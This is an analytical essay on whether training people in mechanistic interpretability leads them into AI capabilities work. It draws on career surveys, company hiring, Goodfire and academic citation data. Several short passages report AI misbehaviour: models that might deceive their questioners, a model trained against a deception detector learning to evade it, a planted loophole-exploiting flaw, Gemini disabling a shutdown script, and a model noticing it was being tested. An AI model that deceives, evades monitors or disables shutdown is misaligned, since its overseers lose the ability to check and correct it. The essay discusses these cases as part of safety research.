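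Someone from MATS wrote in a forum comment that, according to data that follows alumni over time, eight alumni are in safety roles for every one in a capabilities role. If 80% are in safety, about 10% are in capabilities. That is close to the 11% in the example above, so a rate of 20% among the people who did not answer may not be too high. But the commenter didn't say how many alumni the data covered or how MATS classified their jobs.

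### A count from LinkedIn

Searching public profiles can capture people who don't answer surveys. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers 647 LinkedIn profiles of former participants in nine safety and governance fellowships, including 218 from MATS. About 80% still worked in AI safety. In reply to a comment, Clay estimated that 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at frontier companies, which build the most advanced models, without being explicitly on a safety team.

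This is the closest thing to an independent check on MATS's figures, but it is rough. Clay had no formal definition of working in AI safety, said he had been "eyeballing it a bit", and used AI tools to extract some of the data. The profiles include only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn. Someone whose job is now training models might leave it out, so the profiles could miss the same people as the survey.

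The mix of programmes probably lowers the figure too. Over 200 of the profiles come from four policy or journalism programmes (GovAI, Talos, IAPS and Tarbell), whose alumni seldom have the skills to train a large model. If all 30 people came from the other five programmes, the share for those five would be about 7%. But the 30 would also include any lawyers, recruiters and policy staff at frontier companies who had done a fellowship.

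The published figures run from about 1% to about 10%, and the true rate could be higher if people in capabilities work are the most likely to be missing from the counts. Nothing in these figures suggests that most people who train in AI safety go on to capabilities work, at least in their first few years. None of the counts separates interpretability researchers from everyone else, so it is unclear whether their rate is 2% or 10%.

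### What counts as a capabilities job

Even if every alumnus answered, someone would have to decide which jobs count as capabilities work. The person doing "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic" had to choose one category on a form and chose capabilities, but a colleague with the same job might have chosen alignment. Counting such a person as half a move would require knowing how they divide their time, and even that division could be artificial, because the pretraining work might help the alignment work.

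Classifying people by employer is easier and much less accurate. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that a large group of senior researchers left OpenAI around the end of 2020 because they disagreed with its approach to safety. They founded Anthropic, which became a frontier developer with its own safety research programme. A count by employer would record an interpretability researcher who joins Anthropic as a loss to capabilities, even though the person's work has not changed.

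Classifying researchers by employer could count safety researchers as capabilities researchers, as two careers show. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey was about to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic to work on model organisms, which are models that researchers give a dangerous trait so they can study it. Gabriel Wu, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, started in a student group and a mechanistic interpretability bootcamp, and later joined OpenAI, where Wu works on alignment. Clay tried to avoid this problem by excluding explicit safety teams, which is an improvement but depends on what people call their teams.

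It can also be unclear whether a piece of work counts as safety or capabilities. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work", and he and the host, Nathan Labenz, discussed the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it for safety, to get models to do what people wanted, but it also made chatbots useful enough to attract huge numbers of customers and a great deal of investment. Kidd was unsure whether it had advanced capabilities unnecessarily, and thought somebody else would soon have developed it anyway.

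An interpretability researcher who moved to that work in 2020 would have stayed in safety, judging by the work's purpose, but may have contributed more to capabilities than most people on a pretraining team. Purpose is the more practical test for a survey because people can report it at the time, while effects may take years to appear and remain disputed afterwards. But a low rate of moves by that test doesn't show how much the work of those who stayed has helped capabilities. That contribution should be counted among the direct effects of the research, and adding it to the number of people who leave would count it twice.

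### People who move later

MATS surveyed some alumni less than a year after they finished, which is early to judge their career paths. The same timing might be even less informative for recent programmes, because about 75% of fellows now continue into an extension that MATS funds for another 6 to 12 months. A first-year count of alumni in safety research would therefore partly reflect people MATS is still paying to do it.

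The 21 respondents who were working independently seem the most likely to have moved since. One alumnus in the MATS survey had found it too stressful to depend on short-term grants. They had spent years applying for safety jobs that fitted their circumstances, and had started to doubt whether they would add much. MATS did not ask where people like this would go if they gave up. They could move to capabilities work, but they could also go back to a university or into ordinary software work.

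Small yearly losses also add up. If a constant fraction $h$ of the people still in safety leaves for capabilities each year, and nobody returns, the share who have left after $t$ years is

$$1 - (1 - h)^t$$

A survey taken after one year gives little evidence of how many interpretability researchers will eventually move to capabilities work. If a hypothetical 3% moved each year, the share in capabilities would be 3% after one year, 14% after five and 26% after ten. The rate may not stay constant, though. Many of those who leave may do so right away because they couldn't find a safety job, in which case projecting the first-year rate forward would overestimate later moves.

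This limitation is serious for mechanistic interpretability because the field is young. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 papers on it across three venues in 2025, 3.7 times as many as before. With growth this fast, most of the field's researchers probably arrived in the past two or three years, and their later careers haven't happened yet. The few who have been in it for a decade entered a much smaller field with very different job prospects.

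Money could draw some of them away, though perhaps not directly into capabilities. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that frontier companies pay their safety researchers as well as anyone else, and guessed that a junior software engineer there might earn around $350,000. Research scientists at FAR AI, a safety non-profit, earned something like $100,000 to $170,000 by his estimate, although he thought this might have gone up. A researcher who wants the higher salary can therefore get it without leaving safety. But once at the company, they could move to a pretraining team without changing employer or taking a pay cut. Outsiders would have trouble noticing such a move, particularly if the person's job title was "member of technical staff" before and after. (The reasons why a company might want them there are a separate subject.)

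### People who move the other way

Researchers also leave other technical work for safety. One alumnus told MATS that they would probably have improved more as an engineer if they had stayed in their old machine learning job, where the technical problems were harder. This is a weak example of a move from capabilities to interpretability, because MATS doesn't name the topic the alumnus took up, and many machine learning engineers build things like recommendation systems, which do nothing to advance frontier models.

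Nanda's own career is better documented but has the same limitation. By his account in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, he had been fairly sure he would go into finance and came close to accepting a full-time job at Jane Street, a trading firm. Instead, he decided to spend a year on AI safety internships. He then took a job at Anthropic, where Olah mentored him and he discovered that mechanistic interpretability suited him. After that, he considered it largely settled that he would stay in AI safety. Interpretability seems to have helped keep him in the field, a benefit that a count of departures would miss, but his most likely alternative was finance.

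Nanda has said that it is a win whenever a capabilities researcher takes up interpretability. This must sometimes happen, but nobody has counted those moves either. Subtracting them from the moves into capabilities could give a misleading picture of interpretability's net loss of people. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* reports net flows between disciplines in this way, such as a net inflow of 241 to AI from computer vision and pattern recognition.

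If an estimate of the sign of interpretability's net effect already includes recruitment, subtracting capabilities researchers who join interpretability from the number who leave for capabilities would count the same benefit twice. These recruits are already part of $p$, the share who would otherwise have done capabilities work, and the harm avoided by recruiting them is part of the average gain per recruit. People who leave safety for capabilities and later come back are different, since their return shortens the time they spend on capabilities. Accounting for them requires the number of years they spend in each kind of work, which none of the existing surveys records.

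### What a good measurement would need

A better study would start with a fixed list of people, such as everyone who began an interpretability fellowship in a particular year, including those who dropped out. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* took a similar approach with the 342 people offered places on an online course. BlueDot estimated from their applications that 18 were already working on AI safety, and later checked everyone's LinkedIn profiles, websites and blog posts to see who was working on it by then. This method can include people who wouldn't answer a survey, although some may have little information online. BlueDot used it to find people who had entered AI safety, but it could also find people who had left.

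The study would also need a comparison group from other safety topics. If 8% of interpretability fellows moved to capabilities, that would not count against interpretability in particular if 8% of control fellows had moved too. MATS could make this comparison well because it runs streams on both subjects and the fellows start at the same time. The groups would still differ somewhat, because mentors select for different skills, and people who are good at mathematics might get more offers from pretraining teams whatever they had studied. Comparing fellows with similar application scores would help.

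To estimate what people would have done if they had never entered safety, MATS could follow applicants it nearly accepted, since a comparison with other fellows can't show this. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey said they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without the programme, and was less than 70% sure that this was a good thing. If applicants who just missed a place went into capabilities more often than fellows, the programme would probably be reducing the number of capabilities researchers, even though some alumni move into capabilities.

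A study would have to classify people's jobs by the work they do. The simplest way might be to ask each person once a year what they worked on and roughly how they divided their time, then have someone who doesn't know which topic each person trained in sort the descriptions. The survey would have to continue for several years, long enough for grants and fellowship extensions to run out and for some people to change jobs within the same company.

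MATS may soon do some of this. In September 2026 it advertised for someone to build a reliable record of what happens to its fellows. MATS conceded in the advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026), that its understanding of its own impact was "still more qualitative than it should be". The analyst would decide what data to collect and how often, and would arrange for a random sample of informed evaluators to review it. MATS wants to know what difference an additional fellow makes, rather than how many alumni hold safety jobs. The advertisement doesn't mention moves to capabilities work, but the record could include them with little extra work.

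Even complete records might cover too few people, because moves to capabilities work are fairly rare. A study would need roughly 430 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 5% rate in interpretability and a 10% rate in another topic. MATS had trained 446 people in all subjects by January 2026. If a quarter of them did interpretability, that group would have a little over 110 people. About 140 in each group would be enough to tell 5% from 15%, so MATS could soon detect a difference that large by itself. To detect a smaller one, it would have to pool its records with other fellowships.

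## Why AI companies hire interpretability researchers

Interpretability researchers who join an AI company can later move to its capabilities teams, and the company may hire them hoping they will. People in AI safety argued about that possibility in 2024 in the comments on a short forum post, *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*. The post begins with the space race, which took 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak. That figure surprised the author until a friend pointed out that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. The author suspected that interpretability was coming to dominate alignment research for a similar reason, since companies could use it to find inefficiencies in their models and build better products, whatever the researchers hoped it was for.

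Some readers thought the companies had other motives. One doubted that interpretability's commercially useful results bring it much extra funding, and guessed that less than half of the company safety work aimed at preventing an AI takeover is funded because it is directly useful commercially. Another replied that the field's main commercial value was the people it trains.

### The career-capital argument

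Career capital means the skills, contacts and credentials that help a person get later jobs. The commenter who raised it said that interpretability prepares people for ordinary machine learning engineering better than any other alignment research. Interpretability projects usually involve running experiments on real models and writing a lot of code, as engineers on other teams do. The commenter was quite confident that a fair number of young alignment researchers choose interpretability partly for this reason, which gives companies plenty of candidates.

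The commenter argued that AI companies know how to evaluate interpretability work, so junior interpretability posts fit easily into their existing hiring. In this argument, the companies may also expect people in those posts to be more likely than other safety hires to end up working on capabilities. The commenter concluded that this was why Anthropic and Google DeepMind seemed interested in sponsoring internships, junior posts and mentoring in interpretability.

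The first reader to respond distinguished newcomers' motives from companies' motives. The reader thought it plausible, or even likely, that newcomers choose interpretability with a better-paid job in mind, but companies might still hire them purely to do interpretability. If only the newcomers are thinking about later jobs, interpretability's recruits are somewhat more likely than other recruits to leave safety, and a good survey of careers would show this. If companies also hire with later jobs in mind, part of the money that seems to go to safety research is really spent on recruitment, and the field could shrink if companies found a cheaper way to recruit.

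Someone else asked whether the commenter had cause and effect backwards, since an existing interest in machine learning engineering might lead people to choose interpretability. If so, working on interpretability is a smaller part of the reason they later take a capabilities job.

The sceptical reader was particularly doubtful about Google DeepMind. They did not think that its wish to hire for capabilities helped support Nanda's mentoring at MATS, or that anyone hiring for interpretability there was thinking about future capabilities staff. At most, the reader thought, the company might fund its safety team as a whole partly for this reason, which would mostly be a mistake on its part. The first commenter then argued, more modestly, that although Nanda seemed to have unusual freedom, Google DeepMind would be much less happy to let staff spend time mentoring if machine learning researchers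 did not respect the results. That seems likely, but it would also be true of a company that only wanted good safety research.

The same reader found the argument more believable for Anthropic. They thought it plausible that one explicit reason the company takes on interns and junior researchers in interpretability is so that they can work on capabilities later.

Nobody in the thread offered evidence from an actual hiring decision, but salaries provide a little. Anthropic's advertisement for *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, online in January 2026, offered $315,000 to $560,000 a year. Suppose one hire in ten moves to capabilities after two years, which is near the top of the published range for alumni of safety programmes. Even at the lowest salary, Anthropic would have paid ten people $6.3 million to gain one capabilities engineer, when it could have advertised for one directly. Moves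 within a company may be more common than the alumni figures suggest, and the company may welcome an occasional move, but this would be a very expensive way to recruit if Anthropic did not also want the interpretability research.

The argument is stronger for junior posts, which cost less and let a company watch someone work before offering them a permanent job. Anthropic describes its Fellows Program as a way to foster AI research and engineering talent, and offers funding and mentorship "regardless of previous experience". In April 2026, Anthropic's *Join our team* page listed separate fellowships in AI safety, AI security, and machine learning systems and performance, the last of which sounds close to capabilities work. This suggests that Anthropic uses fellowships to find technical staff in general, as the argument predicts. But the company can also recruit juniors who want to work on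 performance directly, so it has less need to find them through interpretability.

Another participant, who had credited interpretability's popularity to its well-scoped projects and quick feedback, saw no need to assume a hidden motive. They said that before a research direction has produced strong results, a company's decision to invest in it depends heavily on chance, such as what appeals to the research leadership and whether a good researcher who wants to work on it is available. They thought company leaders find interpretability far more appealing than philosophical work on alignment, but far less appealing than reinforcement learning from human feedback.

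Tractability is a simpler explanation and accounts for most of the same facts. A project with clear results is easier for a newcomer to finish and for a company to judge. If companies favour interpretability as a source of capabilities staff, their junior interpretability hires should move to capabilities work more often than junior hires in, say, AI control. Tractability alone gives no reason to expect that. Without data comparing those moves, tractability seems the better explanation of why the field is popular, with career capital as an added attraction for some of the people in it.

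In a later review of the rocket post, its author acknowledged that commenters had raised the training of engineers and how easily companies can evaluate the work. The author still stood by the original claim that interpretability is not enough to prevent catastrophe and could advance capabilities a lot.

### Anthropic's stated reasons

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that he and the other founders made interpretability central to the company from the start. His main concern was safety. A model might learn during training to deceive people, and questioning it is an unreliable way to find out, because it could lie. Amodei wanted something closer to a medical scan, which could check a model for tendencies to lie or seek power and for flaws that let users get around its restrictions. Researchers would then retrain the model and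 scan it again.

He was willing to bet such a scan would exist within five to ten years, but he thought extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. As a first test, one group at the company had deliberately given a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other groups had tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools.

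Amodei also expected interpretability to be good for business. Companies can't use AI for some decisions, such as assessing mortgage applications, because the law requires an explanation that current models can't reliably give. He wrote that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage in industries that value explanations, and that competitors who disliked this should invest more in interpretability themselves. He specifically encouraged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to do so.

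This supports the concern Wiblin raised with Nanda that companies would pay for the useful parts of interpretability anyway. But a bank that needs to explain why it rejected a mortgage application has no particular use for a test of whether a model is plotting against its developer.

Amodei's essay does not mention training future capabilities staff. A chief executive would be unlikely to advertise that motive, so its absence is only weak evidence against it. Still, he does discuss commercial motives, and those are enough to explain why a company would pay for an interpretability team.

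The company was still expanding the team nine months later. Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, also online in January 2026, calls interpretability research one of Anthropic's "core research bets on AI safety" and describes a fast-growing team. Anthropic had no vacancy for a manager at the time but was hiring more researchers and engineers. A future manager would have to lead the team's recruiting, including finding candidates and persuading them to accept offers.

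### Researchers who change teams

If a company moves an interpretability researcher to a pretraining team, capabilities work gains only the difference between that researcher and the person the team would otherwise have hired. At a company that pays well and has many applicants, that difference is probably small. Safety work loses a researcher until the company replaces them, so most of the damage may come from the lost safety work. An estimate that already subtracts people who leave safety for capabilities would count these moves twice if it subtracted them separately.

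The difference would be larger if interpretability had taught the researcher something that other engineers did not know. One participant in a separate forum discussion doubted that it usually does, citing Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind project that corrected earlier advice on how much text to train a model on. That advance came from studying how models behave as they grow, without any knowledge of their circuits. The participant compared interpretability to running an economy by getting to know a random group of citizens, which would be useful but matter less than interest rates. If this is right, a reassigned researcher brings good engineering skills and little else that a pretraining team needs. The participant allowed that interpretability might produce real capabilities insights once it works better.

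A company can also use interpretability researchers for model development without reassigning them. The research scientist advertisement mentions an "Interpretability Architectures project" that the team runs with Pretraining. It doesn't explain the project's purpose, which is presumably to build models that are easier to understand. That would be a large gain for safety if it worked. Ideas from interpretability can also go into architectures meant to be more efficient, as they did with H3 and Hyena. Counting the people who change teams would miss any such contribution.

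### Engineers who come for the safety team

A respected interpretability team might also attract people to the company who never work on interpretability. An engineer with generous offers from several frontier companies might choose the one that seems to take safety most seriously, then spend years making its models more capable. In the rocket thread, one commenter offered the cynical hypothesis that companies fund safety partly to attract talent and partly to look responsible.

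Anthropic uses interpretability to appeal to applicants. Its job advertisements describe its mission as creating "reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems", and Amodei followed a call for scientists to enter the field by mentioning Anthropic's open roles. But this only shows that the company thinks the subject is attractive. There is no public figure for how many engineers accepted an offer because of interpretability.

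The effect on capabilities also depends on where those engineers would have gone otherwise. If Anthropic's interpretability team attracts ten of them, and eight would otherwise have joined a rival frontier company while two would have worked outside AI, capabilities work across the industry gains only two people. The other eight change only which company gets their help. A reader who trusts Anthropic more than its rivals will count that as a benefit, while someone who thinks a safety reputation helps Anthropic race will count it as a harm.

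Events at OpenAI might eventually show whether engineers care much about a company's safety teams. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported in July that Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety, was leaving as it merged safety and research under a new vice-president. Stan called this the latest in a long line of safety departures and team closures. If engineers do care, fewer candidates should accept OpenAI's offers after news like this, at least among those who also have an offer from Anthropic. Both companies could check this in their own records.

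### Influence on company decisions

The most hopeful reason to want safety researchers inside companies is that they may change what the companies do. One commenter in the discussion that produced the Chinchilla example dismissed this, because they thought safety teams at most AI companies existed mainly to reassure the public and to reduce the kinds of disobedience that make a model less useful, so it hardly mattered whom the teams hired.

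Another commenter called this very false of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and fairly false of OpenAI. They expected a team's influence to depend on its initiative and its skill at finding safety improvements the company would not resist. For instance, no company wants its model to help a bioterrorist, so a team working to prevent that also serves the company's commercial interests. The first commenter conceded that Google DeepMind and Anthropic might be somewhat better than the others, but still thought the companies were using their teams mainly for the original purposes.

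The bioterrorism example only partly supports the optimist. Where safety and profit call for the same action, a company would probably have acted on the problem without being pushed, so the team gets credit only for making the response faster or better. That could still be worth a great deal, because a company that wants to prevent a disaster may not know how. Staff make the most difference when they persuade a company to do something it would rather not do, but their position is also weakest in those cases.

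*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team still exists. In October, the company defended firing several safety researchers, who said the firings would make safety workers afraid to raise concerns (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). If the researchers are right, adding more safety-minded people to OpenAI will do less good than one would expect from their number, because some of them will keep quiet.

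Merging safety with research, as OpenAI did in July, could strengthen or weaken the safety staff. Safety staff who work alongside the researchers training a model hear about problems sooner and can suggest changes while they are still easy to make. But they may report to someone whose main concern is finishing the model on time. It is too early to tell which effect will be greater at OpenAI.

Interpretability researchers might eventually have more dependable influence than personal persuasion gives them. Amodei thought that scans of a model's internals would probably become a key part of how Anthropic tests and releases its most capable models. If a model had to pass such a scan before release, the people running the scan would have a formal say in the decision and would no longer need a sympathetic manager. Google DeepMind's team has moved in a similar direction since late 2025 by choosing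 problems that arise in current frontier models. Its finding that Gemini disabled a shutdown script out of confusion is the sort of result a developer can act on immediately. An estimate of whether interpretability's net effect is positive or negative would count this influence partly as a direct effect, because the company is responding to a research result. Hiring adds access, since outsiders could rarely examine an unreleased model.

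### Goodfire and the market for interpretability

Researchers can now also work for companies that sell interpretability. The best-funded example is Goodfire, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social purpose) founded in June 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire*. It raised $7 million that August and $50 million in April 2025. It announced another $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, in its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* (February 2026).

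Goodfire calls its main aim "intentional design". Developers currently train a model by feeding it data and watching its overall scores, and often can't tell which parts of the data caused which changes. Goodfire wants to show them what a model is learning during training, so they can encourage some lessons and prevent others. In one project, it halved a language model's hallucinations by using interpretability to guide reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding desired behaviour.

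Goodfire is betting, much as Chris Olah did in 2019, that improving models by understanding them will do more good than harm, but it is using investors' money to do so. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, who previously led a research team at Google DeepMind, argues in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) that scientific understanding has repeatedly revolutionised how people build technologies. He finds it alarming that AI has advanced so far without that understanding.

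Goodfire does not divide its work into safety and capabilities, and many of its projects would be hard to divide. The last two columns below are a rough attempt to divide it.

| Goodfire's work | How it could help safety | How it could help capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Halving a language model's hallucinations | Users receive fewer false statements | The model becomes a more useful product |
| Tracing unwanted behaviour to individual training examples | Developers can fix the cause | They can keep improvements that came from the same training |
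| Monitoring whether a model suspects a test | Developers know when to distrust test results | Little |
| Finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in a biological model | Little | Little for general models, though useful to medicine |
| Debugging training runs at OpenAI | Researchers can catch misaligned behaviour early | Fewer training runs go wrong |

The second row comes from Goodfire's project with Ai2, a research institute that makes its whole training process public. Goodfire predicted how a round of training would change a model's behaviour, traced unwanted changes to particular examples, and tested fixes that did not sacrifice the broader capability gains. Such work makes the released model safer if the developer would otherwise have released it with its faults, and more capable if the developer would otherwise have thrown the training away.

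Some safety researchers also worry that intentional design compromises interpretability as an independent check on models, and Longterm Wiki reports a significant debate over this. If developers train a model to avoid setting off an internal detector for deception, the model might become honest, or it might learn to deceive in a way the detector misses. The detector would show less deception in either case, so developers could no longer use it to tell which had happened. Using separate detectors for training and testing would help, provided the model did not learn to fool both.

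Goodfire presents safety and capability as parts of the same goal. Its chief executive, Eric Ho, wrote in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) that making AI safer would alone justify the effort, but that the company also wanted to unlock AI's full potential. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, McGrath and his colleague Dan Balsam discussed how to balance alignment research with running a business. That balance may be hard to keep if customers will pay more for better models than for safer ones. So far, though, one of the largest potential customers seems to have approached Goodfire because of a safety problem.

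According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026), OpenAI staff spent the summer of 2026 trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. That summer, OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire, a startup backed by Anthropic. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than four times its February valuation. Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026).

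Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) listed Goodfire as one of four organisations that would evaluate OpenAI's models from inside the company. Goodfire's researchers will monitor and debug training runs and work on alignment, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work, but was glad that OpenAI was getting more help with interpretability.

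The episode suggests that the 2024 commenters underestimated the direct commercial value of interpretability, or that it has risen since. A company whose models cause security breaches has an urgent business reason to find out why. The episode also makes the career-capital argument less necessary, because a company that will consider paying $5 billion for interpretability expertise presumably wants the expertise itself.

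Start-ups also change the job market for researchers. Ho guessed in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers in the world, so a firm that hired 15 of them would employ more than a tenth of the field. Goodfire says its team came from frontier companies and leading universities, and that some members left start-ups or non-profits they had founded. It has also announced a fellowship programme for interpretability research. A well-funded start-up could keep some people in interpretability who would otherwise have taken pretraining jobs for the money. It could also draw people away from academic or non-profit work that was free of commercial pressure.

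Classifying these researchers will be even harder than classifying people at frontier companies. Someone who joins Goodfire to study deception and ends up building training tools for customers has moved toward capabilities without leaving the field, the employer or perhaps even the project. A sale could also move all of them at once. If Goodfire had accepted OpenAI's offer, its whole staff would have joined a frontier company, which no estimate based on individual career choices would have predicted.

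## How interpretability affects the standing of AI safety research

University departments usually appoint people whose work their members already respect. Many academics used to regard catastrophic risk from AI as speculation, which made it a poor subject to build a career on. Interpretability might help because it gives safety researchers ordinary experiments to publish. For example, researchers who claim that a particular mechanism lets a model copy a name can disable that mechanism and see whether the copying stops. A reviewer with no opinion about AI takeover can judge whether they did this properly.

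Published interpretability work lets a professor take on students in the field. Some of those students later need posts of their own, and funders and officials looking for experts have a recognised field to consult. Safety researchers who work on other topics could also benefit, if colleagues who respect interpretability come to respect the rest of AI safety. This last benefit matters most to an estimate of interpretability's net effect, but it is the hardest to observe, because a department can hire someone to study circuits without taking AI risk any more seriously.

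Segerie rejected most other arguments for interpretability but thought it worked well as outreach to technical people. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, he praised research showing that Othello-GPT, a model trained to play the board game Othello, had formed an internal representation of the game. He found this useful with audiences who thought language models only repeated their training text. But he already had enough interpretability material for ten hours of classes and saw no need for more. So even if early results did a lot for the reputation of safety research, many more papers may add little.

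### Distill

Olah's journal Distill was an early attempt to get academic credit for explaining how existing models work. An article of this kind set no benchmark record, so it did little for its author's career. Nielsen (2017) announced the launch in *Distill* itself, describing an interactive journal in which readers could work directly with the models they were reading about. To make university committees take it seriously, Distill offered peer review, a listing in Google Scholar and the usual registration numbers. It also turned down articles that had been formally published elsewhere, because the editors did not want academics to think of it as a place for blog posts accompanying real papers.

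Distill (2018) reported that, after little more than a year, the journal had over a million readers and an average of 23 citations per paper. That average would have put it in the top 2% of academic journals, although the editors admitted that the comparison was unfair because they had published only 12 papers and could be selective.

Distill's editors stopped publishing the journal in July 2021. Their announcement, Distill (2021), which Olah helped draft, said they no longer believed a journal like theirs did much to change how institutions treated unconventional work. It said that more liberal institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, while conservative ones were unmoved. The main obstacle for authors was the huge effort and rare combination of scientific and design skills each article required, not the lack of somewhere to publish, as the editors had thought. The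 volunteer editors, several of whom burned out, had put more than 50 hours into some early submissions and then had to decide whether to accept them. They also wrote a fair number of the articles themselves, which some critics took as a sign of corruption.

The editors' verdict deserves some weight because they had every reason to want a different answer. It suggests that a new field cannot gain much academic standing just by setting up a journal with the right credentials. It does not suggest that the research itself failed to impress people, since the editors say the liberal institutions were willing to credit it. The field also got its name from the journal, as Olah first used the term "mechanistic interpretability" publicly in a series of Distill articles that began in March 2020.

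### The researchers who were already there

Saphra and Wiegreffe explain in *Mechanistic?* that Olah wanted to distinguish his work from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image model's answer. Tracing circuits was a new approach among people studying image models. But when his group turned to language models in 2021, researchers in natural language processing had been looking for grammatical structure inside neural networks since at least 2016. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2020 the ACL gave interpretability its own track at its main conference.

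Interpretability of language models was a recognised academic topic before people worried about AI risk began working on it, so its standing today is only partly due to safety research. These newcomers often came from outside language processing, and some from outside machine learning. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their findings on forums, on chat servers and at invitation-only workshops, so many researchers already in the field did not know the newcomers existed.

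Once mechanistic interpretability papers began to appear at conferences, several established researchers complained publicly that the newcomers were rediscovering old results. Yonatan Belinkov, a co-founder of BlackboxNLP, said that one paper ignored a large body of work from the previous five years. This was a bad start for a field meant to earn safety research some respect, because it annoyed the academics best able to judge it.

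Many researchers who already studied the internals of models have since adopted the label "mechanistic interpretability". Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this partly to the millions of dollars in grants that effective altruist charities had given for mechanistic interpretability, and to young researchers' particular excitement about it. Some of the field's apparent growth must therefore be relabelling. Someone who has analysed attention heads since 2019 and now calls this mechanistic interpretability has not necessarily changed their mind about AI risk. But they now have more reason to read safety researchers' papers and meet them at workshops, which may eventually change their views.

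### Who cites interpretability

*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on how other researchers regard interpretability. It covers 185,384 papers, consisting of every paper from two leading language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2023, plus the papers that these cited and the papers that cited them. It also includes a survey of 138 people in the field, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. The paper defines interpretability broadly, as any work meant to give a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or what happens inside them, so it includes studies that never look inside a model. The results mostly describe the older academic community, since much mechanistic research had appeared only on forums and company blogs.

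To compare topics, they calculated the chance that a random interpretability paper had more citations than a random paper on another topic from the same year. Against machine translation in 2023, for example, the chance was 57%. Only ethics and large language models ranked above interpretability that year. Most citations of interpretability papers came from papers on other topics, but this was not unusual for a topic.

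Papers on efficient methods, machine learning and large language models cited interpretability research more often than papers on other topics did. Research on efficient methods tries to make models cheaper to train or run, which is capabilities work. An engineer might cite an interpretability paper because it showed which parts of a model they could remove, and that citation counts the same as one from someone studying bias. A high citation count can therefore indicate academic respect, help to capabilities, or both.

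Mosbach and colleagues also examined 456 papers from outside the field that the ten most-cited interpretability papers had strongly influenced. Over a third of them proposed new methods, including ways to reduce bias and ways to help models learn from examples in a prompt. The second kind could easily make a model more useful, so at least part of the outside interest seems to be in capabilities.

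Half of the survey's respondents said interpretability was important partly because it could improve what models can do, but 90% mentioned understanding models' abilities and limits, and 59% mentioned making models more trustworthy. Most (72%) thought it very important for research on bias, misuse and other effects on society, while 31% thought it not important for engineering large language models. These answers suggest that in 2024 most of the field's academic reputation did not come from helping engineers. However, the sample included many doctoral students and only five full professors, who have more say over appointments.

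Respondents who worked on interpretability, or who read more about it than about other topics, thought it had contributed less to progress than outsiders did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that outsiders may see only the best papers. If so, some of the field's standing depends on outsiders not having read its weaker work.

### Continuing scepticism

In August 2025, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts described a less friendly reception in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a paper for a meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic. He wrote that people in the field were used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal. Some sceptics he had met thought that nobody could understand large networks in any useful way. Others saw AI as a branch of engineering, which advances by trying things and has little need for theory. He also often heard that interpretability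 had not improved models, which he thought was unfair, and he gave the H3 design as one counterexample.

Potts had more trouble answering the complaint that interpretability had not helped safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had needed to identify a circuit. Potts said he still had no success story. He might have one now in Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model detected that it was being tested, which Nanda cited later that year. But a single example is unlikely to persuade someone who dismisses the whole field.

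Potts, who calls interpretability one of his favourite research areas of all time, wanted to recruit more of his smartest colleagues to it. He advised the field to do deeper theoretical work, study things people care about, produce more improvements to models and "diversify away from AI safety". He apparently thinks interpretability's close association with safety puts some academics off, which complicates the idea that interpretability makes safety research respectable. He is only one academic, but if he is right, the association may lower interpretability's standing even if it raises safety's, and the researchers who most want academic approval will have a reason to distance their work from safety.

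### Crowded workshops

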